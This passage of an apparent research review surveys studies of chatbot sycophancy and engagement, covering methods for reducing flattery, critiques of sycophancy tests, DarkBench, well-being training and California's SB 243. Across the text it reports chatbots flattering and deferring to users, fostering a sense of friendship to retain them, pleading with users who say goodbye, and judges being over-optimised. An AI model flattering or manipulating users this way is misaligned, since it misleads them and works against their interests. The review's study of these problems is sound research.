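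Better simulators still can't show whether advice worked, because they learn only from what people typed. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) rewarded a counselling chatbot for how much a person's negative emotion fell during a conversation. Fifteen people rated it more helpful than the alternatives, and it was the only chatbot that tried to recommend actions. But participants picked their problems from a dataset, and the reward doesn't cover anything that happens after the conversation. Like the similar reward in *EIBench*, it could favour false comfort. Giving a reply credit for what happens in later turns can also restore the incentive to influence users.

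Even useful clarifying questions may lead people to check a chatbot's answers less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose chatbot had asked clarifying questions spent an average of 60 seconds reviewing its answer, compared with 81 seconds for people whose chatbot had not. They also opened the sources for 37 per cent of answers, compared with 46 per cent for the other group. Checking less is reasonable if the questions made the answers better, but it makes people more likely to miss the errors that remain.

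### Considering the other people involved

A user who asks about a quarrel is usually the only party in the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, suggest that chatbots take the user's side partly because training ignores everyone else. Their method has the model represent the absent parties:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people whom the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant.
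2. The model in training writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The frozen copy decides whether each reply endorses or criticises the user, and whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto it.
4. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that someone vetoes.

For the user with the silent friend, the simulated friend would presumably veto "You deserve better friends than that". Standard direct preference optimisation can widen the gap in probability between two replies while making both less likely. The training uses a variant with an added term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply.

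The researchers applied the method to four families of open-weight models. The ideal result on each of these tests is zero.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsement, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorses a user who intends to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a user whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
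| Clears both parties when each tells their side of one dispute | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The last test is especially persuasive because it doesn't rely on Reddit's verdict. If two people give opposing accounts of the same quarrel and a chatbot tells each of them they did nothing wrong, it is probably deferring to whoever is speaking.

The trained model also criticised more users whom Reddit commenters had cleared. One possible reason is that the method lets simulated people veto a reply without checking whether their objections are fair. If someone wants to leave a controlling partner, the simulated partner may well veto any reply that supports leaving. The same model that tends to flatter users also predicts what everyone else would think.

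Training the model to stay neutral was not a good substitute for training it with vetoes. When a user admitted to something like cheating on a partner, the neutral model tended to validate the user's feelings without addressing the behaviour. When users stated an intention to do harm, it took a clear position in only 0.6 per cent of replies, compared with 85.5 per cent for the model trained with vetoes.

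### Corrections that go too far

A more direct correction is to train a chatbot to keep its answer when a user objects, but it may then also ignore users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters dropped a correct answer when the user merely suggested another, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when shown good evidence.

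Training against pressure made three of the four models less likely to give in on each of the four sets of questions. In nine of these twelve cases, the model also became worse at learning from evidence for at least one way of presenting it. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed the largest loss, which was on a fact-checking test. Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often on that test, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often.

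Training on examples of both behaviours worked better. After it, Llama 3.1 gave in 26 points less often on the same test and became slightly better at using evidence. But joint training failed to improve both abilities on seven of the sixteen combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one alone. Their questions all had correct answers, so the results don't show how a chatbot would respond to a user who explains that they have already written to their friend twice.

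*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot and human replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. A model judge classed between 91 and 99.8 per cent of replies from three leading chatbots as constructively supportive, compared with 46 per cent of human replies. Human replies more often challenged the person asking or simply gave practical instructions.

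The researchers trained a small model to imitate the human replies, and it pushed back more than the original model. But where the human had challenged someone constructively, most of the small model's replies were merely harsh or cynical. Experienced advice-givers ranked its replies above the original model's only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which would help more in the longer term. Training a model to agree less is apparently not enough to improve its advice.

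A more successful version used human replies only to decide whether to comfort, challenge or instruct. The model wrote the advice in its own words, and reinforcement learning then improved the quality of that advice. In a second study, 159 raters liked this advice about as much as the original model's on first reading, but expected it to help more in the longer term. They also thought it more likely to do harm. The raters were predicting what would help a stranger, so the study gives a better-informed guess about later benefit but doesn't measure it.

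Kumar and colleagues also found that the model judges used in such training can be over-optimised. When one judge picked the best of 64 replies, a second judge's scores showed only 56 per cent of the apparent gain in quality and 28 per cent of the gain in matching the human's approach.

### Do sycophancy tests penalise tact?

All of these methods depend on recognising sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that popular tests of social sycophancy confuse it with receptiveness, which means showing that you have understood someone's view even if you disagree. The tests measure validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing, but a tactful person may use several of these when telling a friend that they behaved badly.

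To test this, the researchers took Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. In an experiment, 200 participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person being criticised would be more likely to listen to them. This was also true of participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong. Rewriting chatbots' replies raised their ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because the replies were already tactful.

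The objection is convincing for tests that count validating language. It is weaker against tests of whether a reply endorses what the user did, because the rewritten comments still told people they were wrong. The main results of Cheng and colleagues and of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come from this second kind of test. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' case against neutral training relies partly on scores for validation and framing, so the objection applies more strongly there. The experiment also measured people's immediate preference for receptive replies and did not test whether anyone took the advice.

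Isley and colleagues propose a different test, which compares a model's verdict when the user describes a conflict with its verdict on a neutral, third-person account. A score of 0.5 means that the user's presence makes no difference on average, and a higher score means that the model defers to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. These scores don't necessarily contradict the finding that models often clear both parties to a dispute, which came from smaller models and a test that used the other party's account. That account changes which facts the model receives, whereas a third-person version can keep the user's selection. A model could therefore score 0.5 on Isley and colleagues' test and still side with whichever party describes the dispute.

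How a developer asks for tact also matters. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, it became more tactful, but its deference score also rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model first wrote its reply and then revised only the manner, it became much more receptive and its deference score hardly changed, at 0.48. Deciding what to say before deciding how to say it may therefore reduce the trade-off between warmth and honesty.

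*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews five ways of measuring sycophancy and finds that none of the studies examined how people perceive the behaviour. It suggests calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers test how people perceive it. More human judgement would help, but perception can't be the final standard, because flattery may be most effective when its target doesn't notice it.

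### Tests that can stop a release

A test protects users only if a bad result can delay a launch. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It promised to block launches over doubtful behaviour, including hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality, and planned to let some volunteers try models before release.

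To keep that promise, a developer has to set a limit before seeing the A/B results and give someone the authority to enforce it. The developer also needs to test for opposite errors, such as flattering users who are at fault and scolding users who aren't, so that a model can't pass by reducing one error while increasing the other. Finding rare faults takes many conversations. A fault that appears in 2 per cent of conversations has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, and one that appears in 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance. It takes about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once. Targeted tests with susceptible users need fewer conversations, if the developer knows who those users are.

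DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test that covers attempts to retain users. It is named after dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into acting against their own interests. Its 660 prompts cover six of these patterns, including sycophancy and "user retention", and language models grade the replies. Sycophancy appeared in only 13 per cent of conversations across 14 models, while one version of Llama 3 showed the retention pattern in 97 per cent of its conversations.

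DarkBench defines user retention as fostering a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is, so the second figure doesn't mean that Llama discouraged people from leaving. A sense of friendship may lead people to return, but the test doesn't measure whether they do, and on a companion app a friendly manner is part of what users have asked for. Batzner and colleagues' general concerns about language models as graders also apply, since a grader may have its own biases and short artificial prompts may not resemble real use.

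A test of how a chatbot responds to goodbyes, like the audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measures the behaviour more directly. A developer could run one on every new version and set a limit close to zero on appeals to stay, because the user has already said they want to leave. The test would catch these appeals, but not a chatbot that keeps people talking by never getting to the point.

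### Training for well-being

Most of these remedies limit a reward that developers would otherwise maximise, but Anderson and colleagues want to replace the reward, at least for people who choose this option. They argue that every provider should offer a mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them.

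Researchers have described three possible sources of reward, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for features of a reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these features predict later benefit. The second is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is a comparison of whole conversations by their results, for instance by asking people weeks later what they regret. Researchers argue that the effort is justified because providers already influence people's lives through the signals they optimise, and rarely check the results.

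The main objection is paternalism. Someone has to decide what well-being is, and a company that trains a chatbot to improve its users may impose its own values or lecture them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons for any challenge, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

This reply answers much of the objection, since asking for a coach is different from having one assigned. But relying on people to ask limits what the proposal can achieve. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three unlabelled chatbots, more than half picked the sycophantic one, and those who most want affirmation may be the least likely to choose a coach. Banning replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would protect these people too, without requiring a theory of what makes a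 good life.

Privacy is a more practical difficulty. To learn how advice turned out, a company must ask users after the conversation ends about their relationships, health and decisions. Anderson and colleagues sensibly want this questioning to be voluntary and minimal, but users who agree to answer may not resemble those who don't.

### What developers promise and what the law requires

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec saying that the chatbot should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, alongside values that include human agency and care. Under it, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that. By this standard, the fact that someone returns every night is not in itself a reason to encourage the habit.

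Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should not flatter users or actively optimise for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

These documents state the companies' aims, but the evidence about their practice is mixed. The three leading models in Isley and colleagues' test showed almost no deference to the user's side of a moral conflict, but recent models from both companies were often sycophantic in the *FIGS* tests. Neither result shows what either company rewards in training or how it weighs return visits when choosing a model. Outsiders would need release records to judge that, including the limits the company had set and any launches it had stopped.

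The law has so far dealt mainly with disclosure and crises. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled;
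- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to adults as well as minors that the companion is not human.

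The three-hour reminder is the closest SB 243 comes to limiting engagement, and it interrupts long sessions without changing how the chatbot was trained to behave. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. SB 243 therefore doesn't prevent a company from training a companion chatbot on conversation length or releasing whichever version brings the most people back.
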